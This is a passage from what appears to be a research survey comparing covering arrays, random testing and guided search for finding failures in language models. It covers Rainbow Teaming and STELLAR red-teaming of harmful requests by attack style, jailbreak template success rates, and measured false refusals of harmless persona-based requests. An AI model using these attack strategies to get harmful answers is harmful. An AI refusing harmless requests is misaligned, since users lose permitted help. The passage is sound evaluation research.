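In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied *false refusals*, in which a model turns down a harmless request. They tested 16 open models on combinations of 15 personas (such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim person"), three tasks and nine phrasings. The tasks were to say whether one sentence follows from another, to rate how polite a text is, and to rate how offensive a text is. They sampled combinations at random because running them all on every text would have taken too long.

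The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensiveness, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The regression includes a separate effect for each attribute but no interactions, so on its own it supports only the claim that refusal rates differ. The average rates suggest that refusals also depend on how attributes are combined. The table shows refusal rates for two of the models.

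| Model | Offensiveness task, no persona | Logic task, with persona | Offensiveness task, with persona | Offensiveness task, with persona and free-form answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0% | 0.15% | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03% | 0.05% | 13.2% | 39.7% |

The task and the persona each produced almost no refusals without the other. Refusals also depended on the form of the answer. A third of the phrasings let the model answer freely, while the rest told it to give only a label. Qwen refused 52.0% of the prompts that allowed a free answer, which adds 17.3 points to its average and accounts for all of its refusals. The same calculation accounts for Gemma's. In these two models, false refusals on this task therefore appear to require a combination of a persona, a sensitive task and freedom to explain.

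That isn't true of every model. Llama 2 13B refused 75% of offensiveness requests even without a persona, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 3B hardly refused anything. These refusals may not all be mistakes, since the prompts ask how a member of a particular group would label something, and a model might reasonably decline to guess.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated classic psychology experiments on language models. The best-known experiment tests whether a participant goes along with several people who give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether it used the textbook task or an invented equivalent, and whether it gave the model an agreeable or disagreeable persona.

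With no persona, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group on the textbook task unless the prompt named the experiment, and then it did so 83% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B needed more:

- Experiment named, textbook task, no persona: 0.4%
- Experiment named, invented task, agreeable persona: 3.8%
- Experiment named, textbook task, agreeable persona: 46.2%

This failure seems to require three attribute values together: an agreeable persona, the textbook task, and a prompt that names the experiment. However, the paper does not report the failure rate for the first two when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. If that rate were also high, the failure would not depend on naming the experiment. In the paper's transcripts, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the right answer and then followed the group anyway, so it may have been acting out the experiment it had been told about.

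Bose's results also include an apparent three-way interaction. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when a choice describes gains, and a gamble when it describes losses. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference between the two wordings was 2 percentage points when the prompt did not name the experiment and 62 when it did. With a disagreeable persona, the differences were 4 and −32. Naming the experiment therefore strengthened the usual effect in the first case and reversed it in the second, so any accurate prediction has to account for the wording, the naming and the persona. Each version of the task used a single scenario, and the results come from only one model.

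### Whether different templates expose different prompts

If one attack template works on some requests and another works on others, success depends on the pairing of request and template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that this is common. In their automated attack, one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another answers it. They gave the attacking model three templates, tried 100 requests on two small open models, and counted how many requests succeeded with at least one template.

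The last column in the table, calculated from their success rates, shows how many requests would succeed at least once if success with one template were independent of success with another.

| Model | Rounds of rewriting | Success with each template | At least one, observed | At least one, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 88% | 93% |
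| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 93% | 96% |

After three rounds, trying all three templates succeeded on 18 or 19 more requests than the best template alone. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary. However, the observed figures are no higher than they would be if the templates' successes were independent of one another, and chance alone would produce the same result. If every request had a 69% chance of success on each attempt, running the best template three times would succeed at least once on 97% of requests.

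Maple and colleagues ran each combination of template and request only once, so their data can't show whether a request succeeded because of a particular template or because it was tried again. The same problem applies to a second kind of attack, which has 36 settings. The best single setting succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral 7B, and every request succeeded under at least one of the 36. The success rate for one setting can therefore greatly understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. To show that particular requests need particular templates, the researchers would have to repeat each pairing several times.

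### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

Another way to check whether low strengths are enough is to test small combinations and see how well the results predict those for larger ones. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) did this for four image models and one language model. The language model was RoBERTa, an older classifier, used here to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes were each absent from its inputs or present at one of five severities.

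With three kinds of change, there are 6³ = 216 combinations of severities. Of these, 91 involve at most two kinds of change and 125 involve all three. The method works as follows:

1. Run the tests with no change, one change or two changes, and record whether the model gets each input right.
2. Train a second model, a random forest, to predict success from the severities.
3. Use it to estimate accuracy for the combinations of three changes without running them.

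If the changes acted independently, the second model would be unnecessary. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would then give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. The random forest can also learn where pairs of changes depart from this rule.

Arif and colleagues report that the method predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of tests, with an error of less than 7%. In the hardest region, where all three changes were at severity 3 or above, the largest error for any of the five tasks was about 11 percentage points. The method also worked with four kinds of change, and adding some tests with three changes improved it. The language task was among the easiest to predict, perhaps because some of the changes to the text had little effect on RoBERTa.

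This is the most direct support for low-order testing in these studies, but it concerns average accuracy, not individual failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 question pairs fail only when synonyms, typing errors and contractions occur together. Those failures would lower accuracy by two points, well within the prediction error for some tasks. A tester who wants a rough idea of how well the model handles messy text could accept that, but finding the 20 failures would still require testing the three changes together. Arif and colleagues warn that the method may predict poorly when three changes have an effect that tests of one or two don't reveal.

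### How many values a failure needs

None of these studies gives the share of failures that need one, two, three or more values, which is the distribution the software rule rests on. NIST has a table of these shares for browsers and servers, but there is no equivalent for chatbots. The regressions describe average effects, and the examples of combination failures come from a few cells that happen to have the right comparison cells beside them.

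Some existing data could yield a first estimate of how many prompt changes it takes to make a model fail. An and colleagues tested questions under all 32 configurations. For each question that a model answers correctly with the accuracy-minded system prompt and no manipulative style, an analyst could find the smallest number of changes that makes the answer wrong. The 164 programming problems that Jadhav and colleagues tested under 27 prompts would allow a similar count. Both analyses would need repeated runs, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

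The count would also depend on the input model. Suppose a chatbot refuses a plain request for malware but answers when the request cites an authority. If every prompt in the test set is harmful, one value, the appeal to authority, is enough to trigger the failure. If the set also includes harmless requests, the failure requires two values, a harmful request and an appeal to authority, because citing an authority in a question about houseplants does no harm. The same behavior would then count towards a different column of the table.

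## What covering arrays find compared with random and guided testing

Nobody has measured how many attribute values must combine to cause a typical chatbot failure, but researchers can compare testing methods without that number. They give each method the same number of tests, or the same amount of time, and count the failures it finds. Software testing researchers have long disputed whether a covering array finds more failures than randomly chosen tests. Language model researchers have added a third method, *guided testing*, which uses earlier results to choose the next test.

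### The objection from software testing

The best-known evidence against covering arrays comes from Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*. They planted faults in software, built covering arrays with a common greedy algorithm, and found that the arrays and random suites did not differ significantly in how many faults they detected. The random suites contained almost the same combinations as the arrays. Schroeder and colleagues did not expect this in every system.

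Bach and Schroeder (2006) presented the argument to working testers in *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*. Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things, so he objects to the hype around the pairwise version, not to combining values.

The main reply came from NIST. In *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that Schroeder's programs had unusually few values per variable. In one program, 16 of the 18 variables had two values, and in the other, 18 of the 19 had two or three. Random tests cover such variables well. The table gives their figures for ten variables.

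| Values per variable | Tests in the pairwise array | Share of pairs in as many random tests | Random tests needed for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 94% | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 85% | 145 |
| 6 | 66 | 86% | 383 |
| 8 | 117 | 84% | 499 |
| 10 | 172 | 82% | 808 |

Random testing needs many tests to reach the last few pairs. Averaged over all the sizes they tried, Kuhn and colleagues needed 3.9 times as many random tests as covering array rows to cover every pair, and 3.2 times as many to cover every 4-way combination.

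They also ran their own comparison on Simured, a computer network simulator with 14 settings. They ran each suite at five volumes of traffic and counted the configurations that led to *deadlock*, in which the network gets stuck.

| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 161 | 2–3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

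Kuhn and colleagues report that random testing was significantly better than the covering array at strength 2 and significantly worse at strength 4. Both conclusions look too strong, because the study used only one array of each strength. Running each array five times with different traffic doesn't show how much results vary between arrays. If 28 random tests find 0.6 deadlocks on average, more than half of such suites will find none, so it is not surprising that the strength-2 array found none. The strength-4 array's lead of 14 deadlocks to 11.7 could also be luck.

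Their explanation for the pairwise result is still useful. A small array has few rows, so it contains few larger combinations, and here the random tests covered 4-way and 5-way combinations about as well as the array or better. A generator that produces a larger, less efficient array may therefore find more faults.

Kuhn and colleagues cite four other studies in which covering arrays did find more faults than random tests. A decade after the first experiment, Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) still described the results as conflicting.

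### Applying the objection to prompts

Prompt attributes often have many values, which favors covering arrays, but chatbots fail intermittently, which removes much of the benefit. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure in the five-attribute chatbot grid when each prompt is run once.

| What fails | How often it then fails | 100-row pairwise array | 100 random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
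| One persona with one format | Every run | 100% | 99% |
| One category with one style | Every run | 100% | 63% |
| One category with one style | 1 run in 5 | 20% | 18% |
| One category, one style and one language | Every run | 13% | 12% |

The array has a clear advantage only in the second row, where the pair is rare and always fails. When the pair fails one time in five, random prompts do almost as well, because they may miss the pair but may also try it two or three times. When it takes three values together to cause the failure, the two methods do about equally well.

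The random prompts here use every value equally often. Against a more lopsided set, the array would have a larger advantage.

### M³-Test's complete record

Wan and Wang ran every combination first and then worked out what smaller suites would have found, which made their comparison of methods unusually precise. They used 1,500 questions about pictures from three public datasets. They changed the pictures in five ways, through blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. They also changed the wording in five ways, through typing errors, slips to a neighbouring key, characters misread as if by a scanner, irregular spacing or punctuation, and stray capitals.

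Each change comes in four strengths, so every question has one unaltered version, 40 versions with a single change, and 400 *joint* versions that combine a picture change with a wording change. Four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, for a total of 2.6 million answers. Two annotators read 300 of the altered questions and agreed that all of them kept their meaning.

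Wan and Wang isolated failures that need two changes together by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in the unaltered version and under all 40 single changes. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

| Model | Questions kept | Fail at least one joint test | Joint tests failed | Fail elsewhere after passing the 25 strongest | Fail elsewhere after passing 100 of equal strength |
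|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.0% | 42% | 30% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.3% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.5% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.4% | 11% | 7% |

The "25 strongest" tests pair each picture change with each wording change, both at full strength. Of the Qwen questions that passed these tests, 11–14% failed a milder version. This can happen because a higher strength doesn't always just add to a lower one. A stronger typing-error setting, for example, may put its errors in different words. The "equal strength" tests, which pair strength 1 with strength 1, 2 with 2, and so on, missed fewer failures, but there are four times as many of them.

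To check whether the failures were real, Wan and Wang then reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and 90% failed again. Of an equal number of matched answers that had passed, fewer than 1% failed when rerun. In 84–86% of cases, the joint version failed again while the unaltered and single-change versions stayed correct. They also reviewed 71 failures that were the only one for their question, where a mistake by the judge would matter most, and upheld 57 (80%).

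Random variation and grading errors therefore explain only a small part of the 26–29%. The number of tests may explain more, because each question had 40 tests with a single change but 400 with a joint change. If a question has a 0.5% chance of failing any test, with one change or two, it will pass all 40 single tests 82% of the time and fail at least one of the 400 joint tests 87% of the time, even though combining changes doesn't make failure more likely. When both happen, the result still counts as a combination failure, because the answer becomes correct when either change is removed. The 26–29% alone therefore does not establish that picture and wording changes strengthen each other.

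The failures are also unevenly spread across questions. Qwen questions that failed at least once did so under an average of about seven of the 400 joint versions, and questions with two or more failures were about five times as common as they would be if every question had the same risk. This affects comparisons between methods because a question with seven failing versions is much easier to catch than a question with one.

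### Four ways to spend 25 tests

With the full record available, Wan and Wang asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with 25 joint tests per question. They compared several ways of choosing them:

- *Random:* any 25 of the joint tests.
- *Pairwise array:* 25 rows, with the kind and strength of each change as separate attributes. They built 64 such arrays and averaged the results.
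- *Strongest first:* the tests with the highest combined strength.
- *Learned order:* the joint tests that the other three models failed most often, on a different set of pictures.

| Model | Affected questions | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest first | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 117 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
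| Qwen3-VL | 170 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The arrays probably beat random choice because they spread their tests more evenly. Every array includes all 25 pairings of a picture change with a wording change, while 25 random tests include only about 16 of them. This matters because some pairings are much riskier than others. Blur with neighbouring-key slips was the worst pairing for both Qwen models, so a random suite that left it out would lose a good source of failures.

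Another of Wan and Wang's results supports this. They calculated what a tester would find using only three of the five picture changes and three of the five wording changes, each at every strength. Those 144 joint tests exposed an average of 57–58% of the affected Qwen questions, hardly more than a 25-row array exposed using all five changes of each type.

However, part of the arrays' lead comes from how the comparison handles duplicates. Some changes have no effect on the input, for instance when a question is too short for a typing error. Wan and Wang skip these tests and replace them with the strongest ones not yet run. Only about 55% of the joint tests for the Qwen models altered both the picture and the question, so perhaps ten of an average array's 25 tests were strongest-first replacements. The gain from covering pairs is therefore probably smaller than the 10 to 13 points in the table.

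The arrays do worse than the strongest-first order because they don't use what a tester already knows. Each pairing of changes has 16 combinations of strengths, and an array has room for only one. It gives a faint blur with one stray capital the same priority as a heavy blur with many errors. On all four models, even the best of the 64 arrays found slightly fewer affected questions than strongest-first did. The choice of array also made a large difference. On Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found 41% of the affected questions, below the average for random choice, and the best found 61%.

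The learned order uses a record of which exact combinations caused problems in the other three models. Its advantage is greatest with few tests. With ten per question, it found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first, but the methods converge by 200. Collecting the record takes 327,000 to 420,000 calls, while using it on a new model takes about 40 calls per question, including the initial screening. The learned order is therefore worthwhile for a company that has already tested earlier models in full, but not for one without those results.

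These results come from fairly small models and from ordinary damage to images and text, not from attacks. The types of damage also have a natural order of strength, but most prompt attributes, such as language and persona, do not. A tester who wanted to use the strongest-first method on those attributes would need earlier results to rank their values.

### STELLAR's evolutionary search

A tester without earlier results can collect them during the test. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe a tool that does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines its most successful tests. It works on rows of attribute values, as a covering array does:

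1. Choose 20 rows at random, and have a language model write a prompt for each.
2. Send the prompts to the system, and have a judge model score each response. In the safety tests, the scale runs from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe.
3. Prefer the rows with the worst responses as "parents", and swap some of their values. For example, "restaurant, Italian, rated 4" and "bar, German, rated 5" can become "bar, Italian, rated 5" and "restaurant, German, rated 4".
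4. Change a few values at random, so that the search can reach values that neither parent had.
5. Write and run the new prompts, keep the most promising rows, and repeat until time runs out.

Sorokin and colleagues, who work at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, used the tool in two domains. For safety, they sent harmful requests to six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, both now superseded. The requests varied in eight attributes, including safety category, politeness, slang, persuasion and errors such as missing words. For navigation, they tested two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one built on public Yelp data and the other a BMW system. The 13 navigation attributes, such as cuisine, price and parking, allow 11.7 million combinations.

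The study compared its search with random choice and with a combinatorial method of strength 4. The safety tests also included *ASTRAL*, which used its own smaller set of attributes. Each method had two hours per run for safety and three for navigation, enough for roughly 1,000 tests. The results are averages over six runs, and the failure counts exclude near-duplicate prompts.

The search found more failures than every other method on every system. In the safety tests, its prompts caused failures 2.2 times as often as the best competitor's, on average. Across both domains, it found 2.5 times as many failures on average and up to 4.3 times as many. ASTRAL beat the random and four-way methods on only two of the six models, and the three performed about equally on the other four. Schroeder and colleagues saw a similar result in ordinary software.

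The result is a fairer test of guided search than of covering arrays. Sorokin and colleagues do not report how many rows the four-way arrays needed or whether the runs completed them. If time ran out first, the tests were no longer guaranteed to cover every four-way combination, which is the method's advantage over random choice.

Another weak point is the judge, GPT-4o mini, which both scored responses during the safety search and gave the final verdicts. On 1,000 labelled safety answers, its *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged responses that are real failures with the share of real failures it flags, was 0.79. If those two shares are equal, about one flagged response in five is not a real failure. Its F1 score on navigation was 0.71. Random tests encounter the judge's mistakes only by chance, but a search guided toward low scores is also guided toward responses that the judge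 wrongly scores low. Some of the extra failures may therefore be the judge's errors, and only a human check of each method's failures could show how many.

### More failures but not always more kinds

Sorokin and colleagues also measured how varied the failures were. They pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar prompts into clusters, and calculated the share of clusters each method reached.

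| System | Model | STELLAR | ASTRAL | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79% | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Safety | Mistral 7B | 82% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
| Safety | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| Safety | Qwen3 8B | 86% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Safety | GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Safety | GPT-5-chat | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Navigation, public data | Mistral 7B | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
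| Navigation, public data | DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation, public data | GPT-5-chat | 96% | – | 88% | 87% |
| Navigation, BMW | GPT-5-chat | 99% | – | 95% | 96% |

On four of the six safety models, random and four-way testing reached more clusters than the search, although they found fewer failures. Sorokin and colleagues say this is because those models fail so easily that almost any varied set of prompts will expose many kinds of failure. On GPT-5-chat, which failed less easily, the search reached the most clusters in all three settings. Random testing may have found too few failures to reach as many clusters. The four-way and random methods differ by no more than two points in any of the ten rows.

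The clusters group prompts by their wording, so they may not correspond to different causes. If a model has one weakness, such as obeying anyone who claims to be a doctor, requests on different subjects could exploit it and fall into many clusters. Random prompts are already spread out, which favours random testing on this measure.

For BMW's assistant, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the system's answers and identified nine types of failure by hand. In one, the assistant misread a slightly garbled request as a switch to German. In another, it told the user to apply a technical search filter. An expert who tests such systems had not seen two of the nine types before. The search found between 48% and 91% of the failures of each type, so the other methods must also have found every type at least once. The search therefore provided more examples of each type, which help engineers reproduce a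 problem, but it revealed no type that the other methods had missed.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, changes the search so that it also rewards prompts that differ from earlier failures. It reports more than a million tests on newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120B, and adds an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating. Guided search again found more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations. The new version found fewer failures than the original search but a wider range of them on all five systems.

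This comparison of variety is better than the first because the clusters reflect both the prompt and the response. Sorokin and colleagues also sampled the same number of failures from each method, so a method could not reach more clusters just by finding more failures. But equal samples also leave out the extra variety a method may gain by finding more failures. The comparison therefore measures how varied a typical set of failures is, not how many kinds the whole run exposed.

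### Choosing a method for the goal

These results don't conflict if testers have different goals, and those goals can differ widely. For example, suppose a chatbot fails on 60% of harmful requests that use role play and on 5% of those in each of five other styles, and the tester can run 1,000 prompts.

| How the tester divides the prompts | Failures with role play | Failures in other styles | Total |
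|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among the six styles | 100 | 42 | 142 |
| 900 with role play, 100 with other styles | 540 | 5 | 545 |

A search that discovers the role-play weakness and moves most of its tests there finds almost four times as many failures, but far fewer of those unrelated to role play.

Guided search is best for finding as many failing prompts as possible, for instance to use as training examples. If results from similar models exist, testing prompts in an order learned from them may work even better. The number of failures guided search finds does not measure a model's failure rate, because the search targets prompts that are likely to fail. It is also a poor basis for comparing two models, because the search will send each one different prompts. A fixed set of prompts, either random or from a covering array, gives a fairer comparison.

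A developer fixing a chatbot gains little from 500 versions of the same problem. Random and four-way tests did well at finding distinct failures in models that fail easily, while guided search did better on GPT-5-chat. A search that rewards variety seems a sensible default for stronger models, though its advantage has only been shown in a few English-language applications and depends on how the researchers define distinct failures. Someone still has to read a sample from each cluster of failures to find out whether the causes differ.

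Only a complete covering array, or a larger suite that contains one, can certify that no combination was skipped. A company may need this to show that it has tested every supported language with every risk category. A guided search might never try a particular pair, so the absence of a reported failure for that pair is not evidence that it is safe. Random tests can eventually reach full coverage, but they usually need several times as many prompts.

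Such a certificate describes what the tester tried and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Wan and Wang's arrays covered every pair of values yet missed 43–47% of the affected Qwen questions. By their figures, a question that passed all 25 tests still had a 13–16% chance of failing another joint test.

A tester with more than one goal can combine the methods. The covering array should run before the guided search because its rows do not depend on any results, and running them shows which values look risky. The failing rows can then replace some of the 20 random rows that the search starts from. Nobody seems to have compared this with an all-random start, but it keeps the coverage guarantee and lets the search start from known failures.

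## How Rainbow Teaming's archive relates to a covering array

A guided search usually concentrates on whatever fails most, but it can also look for a failure in every cell of a grid of attribute values. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) does this for language models, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. For each of the 100 combinations, the search keeps the most harmful prompt found so far.

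Rainbow Teaming's finished archive resembles a small covering array because it has one prompt for every pair of risk category and attack style. The two differ in how they treat all other attributes and in what a failure means.

### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

Rainbow Teaming is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another rather than a single best solution. Rainbow Teaming is based on *MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

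In MAP-Elites, the user chooses some features and uses them to divide the possible solutions into cells. The program picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, and measures the features and quality of the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. The grid of stored solutions is the *archive*.

Some cells may stay empty, for instance because no solution has that combination of features. Mouret and Clune also explain that a user normally can't produce a solution for a chosen cell, because nobody knows in advance which features a changed solution will have. If this were possible, they write, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary, and an exhaustive search of the grid would be enough.

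Prompts come close to that exception because a tester can ask a language model for a misspelled prompt about fraud. Reaching a cell is fairly easy, and most of the work goes into finding an effective prompt for it.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills the grid

The risk categories include fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and the attack styles include slang, role play and emotional manipulation. A language model first writes prompts for the risk categories and rewrites them in the attack styles. The search then repeats these steps:

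1. Pick a stored prompt at random as the parent, for example one from the cell for criminal planning and role play.
2. Pick a target cell, such as fraud and misspellings. The choice favours cells whose current prompts have had the least success.
3. Have a language model rewrite, or *mutate*, the parent once for each attribute, changing the risk category to fraud and then the style to misspellings.
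4. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to its parent. This removes about 24% of new prompts.
5. Send the prompt to the model under test.
6. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the target cell's current prompt produced. The judge votes several times, with the order of the responses swapped.
7. If the new response is more harmful, store the new prompt in place of the old one.

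The judge compares responses instead of scoring them because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that used scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard. Its prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the search had probably selected prompts that exploited the classifier's mistakes.

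After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B drew unsafe responses, according to GPT-4, as did 98% of those for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now several generations old. GPT-4 does not seem to have inflated these rates, since it marked 66% of a mixed sample of 100 responses as unsafe, while people marked 70%.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 with two simpler searches, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cell. Rainbow Teaming beat both, which suggests that a prompt that works in one cell is a useful starting point for others. They also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, using a grid of topic, question word and length. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, while writing each one from scratch filled 90%.

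### What a filled archive contains

Suppose an archive has *K* attributes, and attribute *i* has a set of values Vᵢ. The archive has |V₁| × … × |V_K| cells, one for each K-way combination. If every cell holds a prompt that matches its label, the archive is a covering array of strength *K*, the highest possible, and contains the full grid of combinations. With only two attributes, the full grid and the smallest pairwise array are the same 100 rows.

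The archive and the covering array differ when other attributes matter. The five-attribute chatbot grid adds language, persona and format to category and style, and a pairwise array of 100 rows covers all 564 of its pairs of values. A filled category-style archive also has 100 prompts, but nothing controls their other attributes. If all the prompts are in English, have no persona and ask for a paragraph, they cover only 163 of the 564 pairs (29%).

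An attribute outside the grid can have a large effect. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2 without a system prompt, and the success rate was 92%. With an older system prompt that stressed safety, it was 51%. A tester who looked only at the grid's 100 cells would miss this effect.

Coverage also depends on whether prompts match their labels. Rainbow Teaming labels each prompt with the cell the mutator targeted, and no classifier checks the label. The attack styles also overlap, so one prompt could fit several cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across cells, so the grid was still full but held far fewer distinct attacks. The overlap in the prompts' wording, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

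### What the success rate means

A covering array specifies its prompts before any testing, whereas Rainbow Teaming's archive keeps the most effective prompt found in each cell after many attempts. The archive's success rate therefore describes optimised prompts rather than typical ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations, an average of 20 per cell, and processed prompts in batches of 16 to 64. Even with batches of 16, this produces 32,000 prompts, or 320 per cell on average, of which about 243 pass the similarity filter. If an ordinary prompt succeeds only 1% of the time and all attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a cell is 1 − 0.99²⁴³, or 91%. A search that kept any success would therefore fill most of the archive with successful attacks, even on a model that almost always refuses.

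Rainbow Teaming did better than writing prompts from scratch, so repetition alone doesn't explain its results. But a 92% success rate doesn't mean that the model fails on 92% of role-play prompts, or on 92% of any other kind of prompt.

An archive cell without a successful prompt is better evidence of safety than a covering array row that passed, because the row may represent one attempt while the cell represents hundreds. The search also gives extra attempts to cells where prompts keep failing.

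Archives built separately for each model are a poor basis for comparing models, as is true of other guided searches. The table shows the results of Samvelyan and colleagues' test of prompts optimised for one model on another. They allowed each prompt four attempts and used Llama Guard as the judge.

| Prompts optimised for | Success on Llama 2 7B | Success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 64% |
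| Mistral 7B | 1% | 96% |

Each model looks almost equally vulnerable to its own archive, but Llama 2 resisted nearly everything that worked on Mistral.

An old archive can also make a retrained model look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, and the attack success rate on three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran a new search against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%.

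A tester can get some of the benefits of both methods by logging every attempt, including those the archive discards. The initial prompts, written before any selection, are roughly what a covering array for the same attributes would contain, so their failure rate gives a baseline for judging how much the search added.

### How the archive grows

Adding six personas and eight languages to the original grid increases the number of cells from 100 to 10 × 10 × 6 × 8 = 4,800. The original search used 2,000 iterations, or 20 per cell. At the same rate, searching the larger grid would take 96,000 iterations.

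Each iteration also takes more computation, because the mutator has to change four attributes instead of two. An iteration in the original search took seven batches of model calls (two for mutation, one for the model under test and four for the judge). With four attributes it takes nine, and with 48 times as many iterations the total rises from 14,000 batches to 864,000. The original runs typically took about two days on a cluster of A100 chips, so 48 times as many iterations would take about 96 days, even ignoring the extra mutations. Prompts that transfer well between languages might reduce the number of iterations needed, but this can't be assumed in advance.

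The number of cells grows the same way in other uses of MAP-Elites. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020), which applies the method to designing game rooms, has 25 cells with two features and 78,125 with seven. According to *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016), researchers had used grid archives only with two to six features. One obstacle to using more was memory, and another was that more cells mean less competition for each, which weakens the pressure to improve.

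That paper solves the problem by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, however many features there are. This suits features measured on a scale, such as prompt length. It is harder to apply to language or persona, because there is no obvious distance between a nurse and a student.

### Using a covering array to choose the cells

A covering array is another way to limit the number of cells. The tester could build one for category, style, language and persona, and search only the cells that match its rows. The rest of the method would stay the same, so a successful prompt for one row could still become the parent of a prompt for another.

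| Cells to search | Number of cells | Iterations at 20 per cell | Pairs included, out of 428 | Triples included, out of 2,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array | 100 | 2,000 | 100% | 15–17% |
| Array of strength 3 | 800 | 16,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Full grid | 4,800 | 96,000 | 100% | 100% |

The pairwise version fits within the original budget, and its advantage would mainly be more attempts per cell. The original search's 32,000 or more prompts could already reach nearly every cell of the full grid, but each of the 4,800 cells would get only about seven attempts. With the same number of prompts, each of the array's 100 cells would get 320.

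Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how many values must combine to cause a failure, since a pairwise array leaves out most triples. After the first search, the tester could include more triples by switching to a second array with different languages and personas, using the prompts already found as parents.

Another design would keep one small archive for each pair of attributes. Four attributes form six pairs, with 428 cells in total. Every prompt has a value for all four attributes, so it would be a candidate for one cell in each of the six archives. The archives would record the worst prompt found for every pair of values without fixing the other two attributes in advance.

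Neither design seems to have a published test. Both are inferences from how archives and covering arrays work. A fair experiment would give the array-based search and an ordinary search the same number of prompts, then have people count the distinct failures each found.

### Keeping many prompts in each cell

Published successors have mostly kept the two-attribute grid but changed how they fill its cells. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stores every prompt whose response has more than a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, as estimated by a judge model. Scoring each response separately avoids comparing every new prompt with all the others in its cell. On Ministral 8B, the RainbowPlus archive held an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

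To compare the methods fairly, Dang and colleagues also selected one prompt per cell, either the one with the median score or the one with the highest. The table shows the success rates after 1,000 iterations, averaged over six sets of starting prompts.

| Model | Rainbow Teaming, rerun | RainbowPlus, median prompt | RainbowPlus, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
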